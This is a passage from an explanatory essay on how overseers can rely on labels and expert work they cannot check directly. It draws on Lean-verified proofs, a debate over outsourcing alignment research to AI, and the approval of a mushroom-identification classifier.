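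Moral labels are harder still. Suppose a company with conservative managers and a company with progressive managers each want a classifier that flags unethical advice, and each hires ethicists its managers find wise to label examples. Each classifier could match its own panel 95 per cent of the time and still often disagree with the other. The philosopher Sarah McGrath observes that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose vision is faulty. Nguyen concludes that, where people disagree substantially, no method of certifying moral experts will satisfy everyone.

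The companies can make the labels checkable by having them claim less. If a label means "most adults in a random sample called this cruel", anyone can repeat the survey. If it means "breaks rule 4 of our published policy", an outsider can read the rule and argue about whether the case breaks it. Neither label establishes whether the advice is wrong, but an overseer who relied on it would at least know what it meant.

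### How mathematics became easier to check

Nguyen wrote that he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Proof checkers have since made it possible for non-experts to check some proofs. To use Lean, the best-known checker, someone writes a statement and every step of its proof in a formal language. A small program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can download the files and run the program.

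The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows how much difference this makes. In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the output varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The size of this guaranteed influence depends on the polynomial's degree (roughly, how many inputs it multiplies together) but not on the total number of inputs. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers can't use vastly fewer look-ups than ordinary ones on most inputs.

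In 2019 the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson shared the news in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, then added that they had retracted the proof because a colleague had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, a smaller result the proof depended on. An outsider could not have seen the flaw, and the experts missed it for a time.

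Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the conjecture in November 2026 with an AI model from Anthropic. Lean accepted the proof, and two independent versions of the checker repeated the test. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Aaronson said that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct, and mentioned the Lean check and the experts who had explained the result. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, was therefore deferring too, but with much better grounds than anyone had in 2019.

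Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) notes that the company's documentation leaves this to a human reader. Suppose whoever translated the conjecture had mistakenly required the output to have a variance of at least 2. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and for an output between 0 and 1 it cannot exceed ¼. No polynomial would meet the requirement, so the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and only a reader who knows some mathematics would notice the mistake.

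That reader has far less to check than before. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, is 17.4 million lines long. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need 201 days to finish it. The statement and the definitions it uses make up a tiny fraction of those lines.

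A proof can even pass the test before anyone understands it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Outsiders could rely on the Lean certificate to know that the theorem was proved, but understanding why it was true and judging whether the new methods would be useful elsewhere remained as hard as before.

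### Is work usually easier to check than to do?

Proof checkers are useful because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2023) doubts that most expert work is also much easier to check than to do. He opposes a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. He illustrates the problem with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. A client this ignorant can't tell a good expert from a fraud, and she can't improve by trial and error because she doesn't notice when something has gone wrong.

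In the comments, Jonathan Paulson objected that the post's argument would rule out most white-collar work. Tim Cook could not design every part of an iPhone, he argued, yet Apple makes iPhones because managers can often tell that work is right without being able to do it. Wentworth replied that outsourcing mostly succeeds because the buyer could have done each part herself, or because the product is standard and other experts would catch a bad one. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

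Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic-tank business, paid for a customer-tracking app and got a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that people don't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said that his uncle had noticed, but couldn't afford to keep paying developers for whole apps until he found a good one. Being able to judge a finished product is of limited use to a non-expert who can do so only once, after paying for it.

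Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed projects whose success anyone could see, such as the Moon landing, for which John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize without understanding rockets. Vanessa Kosoy added that if good ideas were no easier to recognise than to invent, someone who solved the alignment problem could never convince anybody else. Even so, she thought a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and get a reckless plan.

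These examples suggest that each side is right about a different kind of work. Checking an expert's work is easy when the result shows up in something the buyer can already judge, and hard when she would need the expert's skill to see it. Wentworth and Fischer nearly agreed on this, since both thought the trouble with alignment research was stating what would count as a solution. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is accordingly most hopeful about the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods, and expects those parts to help with the rest.

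Labels are often hard to check. It takes effort to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The label "edible" doesn't show how it was reached, so a second person needs the same skill as the first to check it from the photograph. The official can make checking easier by asking mycologists to record their reasons, such as "no sac at the base of the stem". She could check at least some of those reasons herself, although she would have to take their word that the sac matters.

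### Conditions for the mushroom classifier

The official can rely on her labellers without being certain about them, but she needs to know whether their mistakes would be discovered and what would happen if they were not. The cases above suggest five conditions for relying on labellers, which the mushroom classifier meets to different degrees.

| Condition | Mushroom classifier |
|---|---|
| An outsider's test, in the field itself or a linked one | Good for naming species, slow for showing which are safe |
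| Labellers whose errors are independent | Unknown until the company says how they worked |
| Labellers who share the overseer's interests | Only in part |
| A category that stays the same | Good for "death cap", weaker for "edible" |
| Mistakes that someone can reverse | Yes for a wrong "deadly", no for a wrong "edible" |

The official can use DNA sequencing to check species names herself. She could first test a laboratory by sending it ten kinds of supermarket mushroom, labelled only with code numbers. If the laboratory knew the ten names but matched them to the samples at random, it would have about a 1 in 3.6 million chance of getting them all right. If it proved competent with these common species, she could have it sequence wild specimens and compare the results with the names that the company's mycologists give to photographs of the same specimens.

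Sequencing identifies the species but does not show whether it is safe to eat. She depends on records of poisonings for that, and they can take a very long time to reveal a mistake. People in France ate a mushroom called the yellow knight for generations before doctors reported in 2001 that large helpings had caused severe muscle damage and three deaths.

She can ask whether the mycologists used the same field guide and whether they saw one another's labels, to find out how independent their judgments were. She also needs to ask about the interests of the company and its labellers. The company wants to keep its users alive, but it also wants an app that gives confident answers, and it may pay its labellers per photograph. Even a well-meaning labeller can have conflicting interests, as NNSA did when it wanted a nuclear classifier to work but also had to keep secrets.

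The agency may decide that species of unknown safety no longer count as "edible", and then somebody must revisit the old labels, even though a species name like "death cap" will mean the same thing next year. With a dated, written definition, the official could tell which labels are affected.

The last condition matters most here because it determines how much evidence the others require. If the app wrongly labels a mushroom deadly, the forager loses a meal and can ask a mycologist for a second opinion. If it wrongly labels one edible, nobody can undo the damage by the time symptoms appear. In the company's test, about one in 87 "edible" labels was wrong. Someone relying on the app to eat one mushroom a week, from the same mix of species, would have an even chance of eating a deadly one within 60 weeks.

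Better evidence could in principle justify the "edible" verdicts. The company would have to test about 3,000 specimens of deadly species without a miss to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the app misses fewer than one deadly mushroom in 1,000. The result would apply only to photos of those species taken in much the same way.

The official could reasonably approve the current app as a source of warnings only. It would display "deadly, do not eat" or "not identified, ask an expert", and never "edible". It would give 90 correct warnings and 45 needless ones on the test photographs, and no warning about ten deadly mushrooms. Some foragers would take the lack of a warning as permission to eat them. Before approving even this version, she should have the company watch ordinary users and count how many eat, or say they would eat, a mushroom that the app did not identify.
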